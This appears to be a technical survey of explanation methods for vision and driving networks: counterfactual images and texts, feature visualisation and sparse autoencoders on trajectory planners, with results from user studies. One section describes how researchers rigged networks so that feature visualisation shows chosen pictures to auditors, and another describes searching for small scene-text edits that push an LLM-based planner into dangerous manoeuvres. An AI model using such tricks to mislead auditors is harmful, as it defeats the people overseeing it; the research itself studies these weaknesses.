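Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning took part through an online form and were randomly split into two groups of 20. Everyone studied 16 photographs and the network's decision for each. One group also saw a counterfactual for every photograph. Both groups then predicted the network's decisions for 12 new photographs, without seeing explanations.

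| | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the network's decision | 52.5% | 70% |
| Participants who mentioned the left side | 0% | 65% |

A gap in predictions this large would be unlikely if the counterfactuals had no effect (p = 0.0028). The second row comes from written answers to questions about the network's behaviour. Thirteen people in the group with counterfactuals used the word "left", compared with none in the other group. One of the thirteen asked whether the researchers had mirrored training images without changing the labels.

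The baseline of 52.5 per cent depends on how the researchers selected the photographs. They chose them so that the network was wrong on half, which kept people from relying on their own knowledge of driving. Someone who judged every scene correctly would therefore have predicted the network's decision only half the time. In ordinary use, with a network that is usually right, people would predict its decisions much better from common sense, and counterfactuals would help them less.

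The group with counterfactuals also saw 32 examples to the control group's 16, because each counterfactual is another picture with a known decision. The study had no control group with 16 extra photographs, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the explanations themselves. It also had no third group with saliency maps to test whether counterfactuals are better than other explanations.

Counting the word "left" is also a rough measure of who found the flaw. In the OCTET supplement, one of the 13 gave the lack of cars on the left as a reason for a prediction, but suspected that lane width and parked cars influenced the network too much. Someone in the control group complained that "turn right" could mean taking a corner or changing lanes.

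The flaw concerned the positions of cars, which OCTET can change, so the study doesn't show how well people would find a flaw that OCTET can't depict. Even with a flaw it could depict, seven of the 20 people never mentioned the left side. Zemni and colleagues take this as a warning about automated tests, which check only whether the pictures contain evidence of a bias, not whether anyone notices it.

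### What a flip proves

When a counterfactual succeeds, the network makes the opposite decision for the second picture. Zablocki (2025), who worked on both methods, lists counterfactual explanations as faithful and attribution maps as not faithful in a table at the end of the talk *Explaining vision-based driving models*. That is fair if the explanation is just the pair of pictures and the two decisions. But people look at the pair to find out why the decision changed, and they assume that the difference they can see caused the change.

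That assumption can fail because the generator changes more than the search is meant to change. Before OCTET alters anything, it has to find a code that reproduces the photograph, and the reproduction is never perfect. Even before any edit, the network made a different decision on the reproduction than on the original for about one photograph in eleven, although Zemni and colleagues had added a term to make the two images produce similar activations in the network. Without that term, this happened for more than a quarter of the photographs.

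So these networks sometimes react to details that redrawing changes by accident. The search could change the same details, so that the viewer sees a car move slightly when a faint change in texture actually changed the decision. Limiting the search to images a generator can produce makes such adversarial changes less likely, but it doesn't rule them out.

The generator also limits what the explanation can contain. STEEX's reproductions sometimes lost lane lines and brake lights. If the generator can't draw brake lights, no counterfactual will show them, however strongly the network depends on them. So a feature's absence from the pictures is weak evidence that the network ignores it.

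One remedy is to test the visible difference separately. Zablocki describes a later method, GIFT, that collects many counterfactuals, has one model describe the changes in words, and has another propose general rules, such as "dense traffic in the left lane prevents a right turn". The researchers then use an image editor to add or remove traffic in the left lane and measure how the classifications change. This rule scored 47 on a scale from 0 (no causal effect) to 100 (a perfect one). The candidate rules need testing because others, such as one about a bright dashboard, came from incidental differences between the pictures. The editor is also a generative model and may introduce other changes, but an effect is more believable if it appears under two different ways of altering the image.

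### The nearest change

Even without hidden changes, a busy street scene has many valid counterfactuals. Jacob and colleagues mention changing the lights, the road markings or the visibility, and adding pedestrians. They kept the layout fixed partly so that users wouldn't have to sort through all these counterfactuals.

Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object to this kind of restriction. A counterfactual should lie just across the decision boundary, which separates inputs that lead to different decisions. If a user allows only the traffic lights to change, the search may return a large change to the lights when a smaller change to a car would have altered the decision. The result may then lie far from the boundary and give a biased account of the network.

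The argument is correct about distance, because a search limited to some of the options can never find a smaller change than a search over all of them. It is weaker when the user wants to know how the traffic light would have to look, since a change to a car wouldn't answer that question. STEEX and OCTET also don't require the user to select anything, although STEEX always keeps the layout fixed.

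SAFE lets a saliency map guide the changes instead. Grad-CAM produces a map s of the regions that matter to the decision, and a generator learns to alter the photograph x into a counterfactual x′. One term in its training loss penalises changes elsewhere:

L_fuse = ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁

The symbol ⊙ means that the two images are multiplied pixel by pixel, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute values. A change of 10 adds 1 to this sum at a pixel with a saliency of 0.9, and 9 at a pixel with a saliency of 0.1.

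In one scene, SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light, and the decision changed from "stop" to "go". These changes look sensible, but because SAFE made all three at once, it is unclear which of them mattered. Jacob and colleagues resolved the same ambiguity by restricting the search.

SAFE takes its restriction from a Grad-CAM map instead of from the user, so any mistakes in the map affect the result. Because the map shows what supports the current decision, it may also leave out an empty stretch of road where adding a car would change that decision. SAFE trains one generator for all the photographs instead of searching for the smallest change to each. The training keeps rewarding pictures that look more clearly like the opposite class, which may push them farther past the decision boundary than necessary. Samadi and colleagues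 don't measure how far their pictures are from the boundary.

SAFE flipped the decision for 93.8 per cent of images, compared with 97.3 per cent for STEEX and 96.1 per cent for OCTET, but scored much better on realism and on similarity to the original. However, the figures for the other two methods came from their published papers, which used larger images and a different classifier. In SAFE's own experiments, increasing the penalty fivefold was meant to keep images closer to the original, but the average change per pixel rose from 0.021 to 0.026.

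### Ruling out the wrong reasons

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also restrict the search, but to avoid changing "spurious" factors, which correlate with the correct label without causing it. For a traffic sign, for example, they consider a change of content informative and a change of shape much less so.

They start from an adversarial attack and use a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to filter out meaningless patterns. The search solves

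arg min over x′ of L(F(x′), y′) + α L_S(z, z′)

where F is the classifier with the filter in front of it and y′ is the desired decision. A separate network tries to predict the label from the spurious factors alone, giving z for the original image and z′ for the altered one. L_S penalises any difference between the two, and α sets how strongly.

A factor can be irrelevant to the correct answer and still determine the network's answer. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the network may rely on spurious factors, but argue that changing them rarely gives a useful explanation. That may be right for someone who wants advice on how to get a different decision, but leaving those factors unchanged removes evidence that someone looking for faults needs. In OCTET's study, a car on the left was irrelevant to turning right, so a perfect version of Qiao and colleagues' method would have left it unchanged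 and hidden the planted flaw.

An experiment by Qiao and colleagues suggests the same thing. The method flipped fewer decisions as they raised α for a network that recognises smiles. They explain that many of the flips at low α had come from spurious shortcuts. If so, the network was using those shortcuts, and the cleaner pictures made at high α hid this. They describe the high-α pictures as "more faithful to causal semantics", which means faithful to how the world works, and this can differ from how the network makes its decisions.

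GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, also rated the counterfactuals out of 10, partly on whether the altered regions were causally relevant. Such ratings measure plausibility. On driving scenes, the method with the penalty scored 7.77 and an earlier method without it scored 7.86.

### Scenes described in words

Some driving models take a written description of the traffic instead of a photograph, which makes the changes easier to list. In *DRIV-EX*, Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) searched for counterfactual descriptions for LC-LLM, a language model fine-tuned to plan lane changes on highways. The descriptions follow a fixed template, and the search may alter only its variable entries, such as vehicle types, speeds and positions.

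DRIV-EX uses gradients to shift the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text, towards the desired decision, but the shifted embeddings seldom correspond to sensible text. So a copy of the language model without the driving training rewrites the description piece by piece, choosing at each position i

xᵢ = arg max over v of (lᵢ(v) + Bᵢ(v) + B′ᵢ(v))

Here v is a candidate piece of text, l is high if v reads naturally after the preceding text, B is high if v is close to the shifted embedding, and B′ is high if v is close to the original text. After 15 rounds, DRIV-EX returns the version closest to the original among those that flip the decision.

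Cardiel and colleagues chose scenes in which the recorded driver's path threatened a collision within four seconds but the planner had picked a safe manoeuvre. They looked for small changes to the scene descriptions that would make the planner choose the dangerous manoeuvre instead. To count as a success, an altered description had to flip the decision, fit the template exactly and stay close to the original in meaning. With Llama 3 as the language model, DRIV-EX succeeded in 61 per cent of cases. PEZ, an older method that uses only gradients, flipped 97 per cent of the decisions, but fewer than half of its descriptions fitted the template. It is easy to flip many decisions if the text doesn't have to make sense, much as with adversarial images.

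DRIV-EX was tested on two planners trained with planted shortcuts. One planner's decisions depended on whether its own vehicle was a car or a truck, and the other's on the last digit of the surrounding vehicles' speeds. For the first planner, DRIV-EX changed the vehicle type in 89.5 per cent of cases and other entries in 8 per cent. For the second, it changed the digits in 52.9 per cent of cases and other entries in 5.3 per cent, but the new digit matched the planted rule in only 34 per cent of cases. The digit shortcut was therefore visible across many examples, but a single counterfactual would often not have revealed it.

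DRIV-EX can't add or remove a vehicle, because the description has to keep the same length. It also needs access to the model's weights. A description that fits the template may still describe a physically odd scene.

For a planner with no planted shortcut, the car's sideways speed changed in more than half of the counterfactuals that turned "keep lane" into a dangerous move to the right. The original speeds were between −0.43 and 0, and the altered ones were between −4.0 and −0.47, where negative means rightwards. Cardiel and colleagues call the use of sideways speed a shortcut that the planner prioritizes over safety. A car already moving quickly to the right is usually changing lanes, so the association is reasonable, but the planner is wrong to follow it when the lane isn't clear.

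Retraining the planner without sideways speed and acceleration, to see whether it would drive more safely, reduced collisions on the validation data by only about 2 per cent, from 753 to 736. Removing all speeds and accelerations reduced collisions to 631 but nearly doubled the error in the predicted distance along the road.

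## Images synthesised to excite a neuron

Feature visualisation changes random noise until a chosen part of the network responds strongly, unlike a counterfactual search, which starts from a real scene and changes it as little as possible. Researchers use the synthesised picture to work out what the chosen part has learned to detect in general, whereas saliency maps and counterfactuals explain one input at a time. The picture depends heavily on the limits the researcher puts on the search that produces it. In experiments, ordinary photographs helped people predict a neuron's responses at least as well as these pictures did, and usually better.

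Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the version that most later studies test. The search looks for

x* = arg max over x of a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the activation of the target for image x, R(x) is a penalty on unwanted images, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The network's weights stay fixed. Without the penalty, each step of the search is the one given in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025):

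x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

This moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and η sets the step size. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for each picture.

### One neuron, three pictures

Suppose a neuron has two input pixels, weights of 3 and 4, and no bias, so its activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so without a limit on the input, the search keeps making both pixels brighter and never reaches a best input. The researcher therefore has to set a limit, and that choice determines which input the search finds.

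| Limit on the input | Best input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Length, √(x₁² + x₂²), at most 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| Each value at most 1 | (1, 1) | 7 |
| Sum of absolute values at most 1 | (0, 1) | 4 |

All three inputs are correct solutions for the same neuron. Someone who saw only (0, 1) would think the neuron ignores the first pixel, and someone who saw only (1, 1) would think it weighs the two pixels equally. The first input happens to show the true ratio of the weights.

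A penalty has the same kind of effect. Subtracting 2.5(x₁² + x₂²) from the activation makes the best input (0.6, 0.8) again. If the researcher also subtracts 5(x₁ − x₂)², which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, the best input becomes (0.68, 0.72), an almost uniform picture, although the neuron hasn't changed.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

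exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

The second factor acts as an assumption about which images are likely, regardless of what excites the neuron. A researcher who adds a smoothness penalty assumes that images are smooth, so some of the smoothness in the picture comes from that assumption.

### The choice of target

The search can target a single neuron or a whole feature map. A single neuron responds to only a patch of the image, whereas a feature map responds to the same pattern at every position, so the search tends to repeat the pattern across the picture. Olah and colleagues targeted feature maps for most of their pictures. For a whole layer, they used the DeepDream objective, which sums the squares of the layer's activations and so strengthens whatever already excites the layer.

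Olah and colleagues got better images by maximising a class's raw score than by maximising its probability. The usual explanation, which led Simonyan and colleagues to prefer raw scores, is that a class's probability can be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. Olah and colleagues suggest that probabilities may just be harder to optimise.

The synthesised images also vary with the neuron's depth in the network. Olah and colleagues studied GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception-V1. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the Google Research blog post that announced their article, describes a progression from edges in the early layers to textures, patterns and finally parts of objects.

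A single picture can mislead about any of these targets because it shows only one way to excite them. The picture for one feature map in GoogLeNet had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues generated several pictures together, using an objective that also rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. Photographs that excited the feature map were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. Rewarding difference can also add unrelated details, such as eyes. Another feature map responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggested to Olah and colleagues that single neurons may not be the right units to explain.

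### Keeping out the noise

Without constraints, the search produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the target. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples and describe three families of constraints that suppress them.

Frequency penalties discourage rapid variation between neighbouring pixels, either through a term like the one in the two-pixel example or by blurring the image at every step. They remove noise but also soften real edges, so the image synthesised for a neuron that detects fine stripes would be misleadingly smooth.

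Random transformations shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each optimisation step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. This removes patterns that excite the target only in one exact position, but keeps larger shapes.

Learned priors restrict the search to realistic images, such as those a generator can produce, much as STEEX and OCTET did for street scenes. They give the most photographic results, but the viewer can't easily tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

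Olah and colleagues also adjusted the strengths of the waves of different frequencies that make up the image, scaled to have equal energy, instead of adjusting its pixels directly. This reduced the noise and gave quite different pictures. They couldn't tell whether this change only speeds up the search or also acts as a hidden constraint.

The simplest option, at the far end of this range, is to search a dataset for the photographs that excite the target most. Photographs are realistic, but they also contain things that merely accompany the cause of the response. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs will show whole dogs. Olah and colleagues argue that synthesis has the advantage here because it separates the causes of a response from the things that usually appear with them. Experimenters can test that claim by asking people to predict how a neuron will respond.

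### Synthesised pictures against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited one of GoogLeNet's feature maps and nine that did the opposite, then judged which of two new photographs would excite the feature map more. In some trials the eighteen images were synthesised, and in others they were photographs from ImageNet.

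The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthesised images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without either, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72 per cent of the time with synthesised images and 91 per cent with photographs. When participants saw only a single exciting image, the figures were about 65 and 73 per cent. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps that looked easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

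Photographs have an advantage in a test about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network handles natural images, which is a fair answer for anyone who intends to use the network. But their test doesn't address the claim about causes, because a participant can choose between a photograph of a dog and one of a bridge without knowing whether the neuron responds to the dog's eyes or its fur.

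Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more. If synthesised images isolate causes, they should have helped most on this task.

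Synthesised images helped participants about as much as photographs did. Participants with synthesised images were right 67 per cent of the time, and those with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch scored 66 to 67 per cent. Participants without any aid scored 60 per cent. Simply choosing the copy whose covered patch had less contrast, without using any information about the unit, scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the paid participants.

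The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered. This limited how well anyone could do with any of the aids, and it may have hidden a small advantage for synthesised images, but not a large one.

Both studies used GoogLeNet. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first test to nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than synthesised images for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

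For two of the networks, the researchers also made the choice harder by replacing the most and least exciting photographs in the dataset with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy then fell close to chance with synthesised images and dropped sharply with photographs. The scores of 80 or 90 per cent therefore reflect how well people recognise the images that most excite a unit, much more than how well they understand its ordinary behaviour.

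### A network altered to show the wrong picture

A developer can also deliberately make these images misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that feature visualisation produced whatever image they chose, while the networks still classified photographs almost exactly as before.

Their first method relies on the fact that a synthesised image never looks like a photograph at any stage of the search. They trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. Three new units combine them:

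B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a large constant. Let k be 100, and suppose that an image gives D an activation of 5 and F an activation of 2. If it is a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 2, and A copies the feather unit. If it is a synthesised image, E is 0, so B is 5, C is 0, and A copies the doughnut unit. Someone who visualises A will see a doughnut, although A responds to feathers in every photograph that the classifier recognises as one.

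Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of Inception-V1, giving each class the visualisation of another class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, and the drop occurred because the classifier E makes a few mistakes. By replacing D with a filter that stores a fixed image, they could make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

The second method needs no classifier, because synthesised images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, the researchers added filters that switch on only when the activation rises above the highest level that photographs had produced. Above that level, the filters steer the search towards a picture the researchers chose. All 512 units in the layer then gave nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

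These results matter to a regulator who receives a network from a company with something to hide, but they don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. Someone who knows to look can also easily uncover the first trick, because D and F still give their own pictures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but expect that developers could invent new tricks as auditors learn to detect the old ones.

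### Ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unaltered Inception-V1 processes a synthesised image in the same way as photographs of the same class. They generated ten images for each of ten classes and compared the activations in every layer. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

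In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored near 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as an aeroplane is. The similarity rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the low scores, because in all but the last few layers, photographs from a dataset with none of ImageNet's classes still resembled others of their own class more closely than the synthesised images resembled theirs.

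The test by Geirhos and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that synthesised pictures reveal a network's intermediate steps. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which is too strong for the evidence. A synthesised picture of feathers correctly shows what excites a feather unit, even if the activations in earlier layers differ from those for a photograph. The test also covered only one network, one method and the class units of the last layer, whereas most of Olah and colleagues' pictures show units in the middle of the network.

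Passing the test would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What the highest point leaves open

Their third argument is mathematical. Bilodeau, whose theorem on attributions appeared earlier, is a joint first author of the study. At best, feature visualisation finds the inputs that produce a neuron's highest and lowest activations. They ask how well someone who knows those two inputs and their activations can predict the activation for any other input.

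Consider two units that respond to a single brightness value between 0 and 1, each with an activation of 0 at brightness 0 and 1 at brightness 1. The first stays at 0 until brightness 0.9 and then climbs steeply, while the second reaches 0.99 by brightness 0.1 and then rises slowly to 1. At brightness 0.5, their activations are 0 and just over 0.99. A viewer who knows only the activations at brightness 0 and 1 must make the same prediction for both units. Predicting 0.5 is wrong by about half the range for both, and a much higher or lower prediction is further off for one of them.

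Geirhos and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For neural networks, no method of predicting an activation from the pictures can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint of the range, which is off by at most half the range. Nor can any method guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function only increases doesn't help.

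Even a linear function can be left ambiguous by its minimum and maximum if it has more than one input. If each pixel must lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem assumes, a neuron with weights (3, 4) has its minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and its maximum of 7 at (1, 1). So does a neuron with weights (6, 1), but for the input (1, 0) the first gives 3 and the second gives 6. If the input's length were limited to 1 instead, the two neurons would have different best inputs, (0.6, 0.8) and about (0.99, 0.16). This distinguishes them only because we already know that both are linear.

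The theorems concern worst cases, so they show that the pictures come with no guarantee but don't establish how often trained networks behave as badly as the examples. People did better than chance in the experiments, which Geirhos and colleagues don't see as a contradiction. A person's guesses may happen to suit a particular unit, but the picture doesn't show whether they do.

They found a hint that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people were more accurate on units for which the search changed direction less in its first few steps (correlation −0.36 between change of direction and accuracy). A second measure of simplicity, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to accuracy. For now, they recommend using feature visualisation to suggest ideas about a network rather than to confirm them, and always looking at photographs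 as well.

### More realistic pictures

Most newer methods try to make the pictures look more natural. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave's strength stays fixed and the search changes only how the waves line up, so the picture stays closer to natural images.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations inside the network match the distribution of those from real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the references are photographs of that class, and for an inner neuron they are the image patches that excite it most. The method can also weight the activations by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to keep out irrelevant backgrounds that appear in the references.

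VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate network, correctly classified 67 per cent of VITAL's pictures of ResNet-50's classes, 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs. In a study, 58 people also gave VITAL's pictures far more high ratings, and their descriptions of those pictures came closer to the correct class.

Part of this success comes from the references VITAL uses. A picture built to match photographs of a class will resemble that class, but it may also include whatever usually appears alongside it, which was the original objection to using photographs. LRP removes this accompanying content only to the extent that its relevance scores are correct. For inner neurons, participants rated how well each picture matched the patches that excite the neuron most, and VITAL uses the same kind of patches as its references.

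Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as the prior. Instead of searching for one best image, they draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βa(x))

where p(x) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose there are only two possible images, a common one with probability 0.9 and activation 1, and a rare one with probability 0.1 and activation 3. A search for the highest activation always returns the rare image. With β at 1, the samples show the common image 55 per cent of the time, and with β at 2 only 14 per cent. The formula makes the compromise between typical and exciting images explicit, but somebody still has to choose β.

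Four people and two AI models rated pictures for 100 features of the vision network DINOv3, without knowing which method made each one. The people gave Zhou and colleagues' pictures an average of 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO's. These ratings measured plausibility, because the raters judged how clearly a set of pictures conveyed a shared idea. They did not rate any photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network uses.

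The features in that study came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, not from single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one thing, unlike the feature map that responded to cats, foxes and cars. *SALVE* (2025) applies the older method of penalties and random transformations to features of this kind.

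*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) synthesises images to excite features inside an image generator and compares them with examples from a dataset. For one feature, the dataset examples showed human figures. The synthesised images also showed a human figure at two of the three stages of image generation where the feature was most active, but at the third they were plain.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) explains a feature using a set of images that includes real ones that excite it strongly or weakly and altered ones reconstructed after turning the feature up or down. It then tests the explanation by asking which of two images excites the feature more, the same question Borowski and colleagues put to people.

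## Concepts extracted from an end-to-end driving planner

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on two driving planners, named some of the units and traced how the units affected the planners' scores. Switching off three units in one planner raised its benchmark score from 0.496 to 0.593. They reasonably take this as evidence that the units play a part in the planner's decisions. It is much weaker evidence that anyone understands those decisions, because they never named the three units, and the planner scored 0.552 with a larger autoencoder and every unit left on.

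### Planners that score trajectories

Both planners score a set of candidate trajectories and choose the best. GTRS, from *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), scores 8,192 fixed trajectories and 100 that a diffusion model generates for the scene. iPad, from the paper of the same name (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), starts with 64 rough proposals and refines them in four rounds.

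The planners learn to predict how well each trajectory would do on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. NAVSIM simulates a car that follows the trajectory for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Motzkus and Bernhard report a version of its score called EPDMS. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the formula:

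EPDMS = C × A × D × L × (5P + 5T + 2K + 2H + 2E) / 16

Every quantity lies between 0 and 1. The first four measure whether the car avoids causing a collision, stays on the drivable area, drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. In the brackets, P is progress, T is keeping a safe time to collision, K is lane keeping, and H and E measure comfort. A car that leaves the drivable area gets 0 for A and therefore 0 overall, while one that makes half the possible progress but is otherwise perfect loses only about 0.16.

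iPad predicts a single overall score. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each part of the score, so a researcher can ask what affects its predicted progress without mixing in its predicted collisions.

### How the autoencoder works

For each trajectory, the planner computes a list of numbers, x, just before it assigns a score. The autoencoder converts x into the activations of m units, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, the activations (3.1, 0.2, 1.7, 0.9) become (3.1, 0, 1.7, 0). The autoencoder then rebuilds x by adding up one learned direction d for each active unit, scaled by the unit's activation z:

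x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training minimises the average squared error over N examples,

loss = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

and an extra term revives units that have stopped activating. The planner's own weights stay fixed. Nothing in the loss rewards units that people can understand, so each direction becomes a concept only when someone manages to name it.

Autoencoders usually have many more units than x has numbers, because networks seem to represent more features in a layer than it has neurons. Motzkus and Bernhard chose 256 units and looked for a layer of about 256 numbers, so their autoencoder has little or no room for extra features. It keeps 64 units active at once, a quarter of the total. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) kept 24 of 384 units active for another planner that scores trajectories.

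### Naming the units

The simplest way to name a unit is to look at the scenes that activate it most. Motzkus and Bernhard also grouped units that tend to be active in the same scenes, so they could name a whole group at once. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other road users, and a third to straight roads. Several units responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

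The number of groups depends on the correlation threshold. When Gagvani and colleagues linked any two units whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.20, nearly all the units fell into one group. Thresholds of 0.35 and 0.40 gave four and six groups. The four main groups remained at 0.40, and a different clustering method put 94 per cent of the units in the same groups, so the structure isn't an artefact of one setting. The groups matched the intended route (straight, left or right) with 98 per cent accuracy. The planner receives the intended route as an input, which makes this accuracy less surprising.

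For heatmaps, Motzkus and Bernhard used a method from *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). Concept relevance propagation (CRP) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to single units. In LRP, a unit with activation zᵢ and weight wᵢ receives

Rᵢ = R × zᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ

where R is the relevance to be divided. Suppose three units have activations of 1, 3 and 4 and weights of 5, 1 and −0.5, and together give a trajectory a score of 6. Their relevances are 5, 3 and −2, which add up to 6. To draw a map for the third unit alone, CRP sets the other two relevances to zero and passes the −2 back to the pixels.

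Motzkus and Bernhard give several reasons why these maps may mislead. A unit may respond to the composition of the whole scene, or to lighting or weather, which have no specific location in the image. It may respond everywhere except at the object it concerns. It may depend on the car's speed, which isn't in the image. In GTRS, the convolutional layers also tend to produce strong relevance in the middle of the image regardless of the unit, which can hide the unit's own signal.

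Interpreting a map also requires knowing what the input image contains. Units 170 and 191 both highlight the car ahead. Motzkus and Bernhard think one unit responds to an earlier moment and the other to a later one, because the left and right sides of their input show two time steps. Li and colleagues describe GTRS's input differently, as joined views from three cameras. With that input, the same two maps would suggest that the units respond to different positions rather than different times.

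Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such names more directly in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, using driving models that predict both the scene and the car's actions. Their units were small groups of directions instead of single ones. They scored how well the place where a unit responds matches a labelled object, with 1 for a perfect match. In one set of experiments, the best unit for roads averaged 0.65, the best for cars 0.32 and the best for traffic lights only 0.05. No single unit reliably marked where traffic lights were in these tests, though a planner may still hold information about them.

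A name based on scenes may also fail to predict what a unit does. Gagvani and colleagues measured how each unit's activity was associated with features of the planned trajectory in ordinary scenes, such as harder braking. They then increased the unit's activity and measured how the trajectory changed. The association and the effect had the same direction for 57 per cent of units for braking, 60 per cent for sideways movement and 40 per cent for curvature, where chance would give 50 per cent. Strong associations were better predictors, at least for sideways movement, where the size of the association and the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.69.

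### A camera that made no difference

Motzkus and Bernhard also removed the planners' inputs one at a time. When they removed iPad's rear camera, no unit's activation changed, and they found no measurable gradient of the score with respect to that camera's input. They suggest that the planner didn't learn to use the rear view because its training data didn't make it useful, and that other models trained on NAVSIM data may have the same problem.

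iPad's design offers another explanation. According to Guo and colleagues, the planner collects image features only around the points where its planned positions appear in each camera's view. The planned positions of a car driving forwards will seldom appear in the rear view. If that is the cause, better training data alone wouldn't fix it, and a planner with a different design might use the rear camera after training on the same data.

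### Choosing an autoencoder

Motzkus and Bernhard trained twelve autoencoders on GTRS. Some were Matryoshka autoencoders, in which the first few units must reconstruct x on their own, so that general features come first. In an archetypal autoencoder, each direction must be a weighted average of real examples. The table shows seven of the twelve. "Match with speed and command" measures how well single units track the car's speed, acceleration and driving command. It is the correlation between each of these variables and the unit that tracks it best, averaged over the variables.

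| Type | Units | Active at once | Variance explained | Match with speed and command | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64 | 16 | 0.965 | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| Top-k | 128 | 32 | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| Top-k (chosen) | 256 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 64 | 0.990 | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 128 | 0.992 | 0.76 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 0.996 | 0.79 | 0.524 |
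| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 0.873 | 0.53 | 0.151 |

Without an autoencoder, GTRS scored 0.524. An autoencoder never reproduces x exactly, and a small error can change which trajectory the planner chooses. The size of the error doesn't reliably predict how much worse the planner drives. The autoencoder with 128 units explained more of the variance than the one with 64, but the planner drove worse with it.

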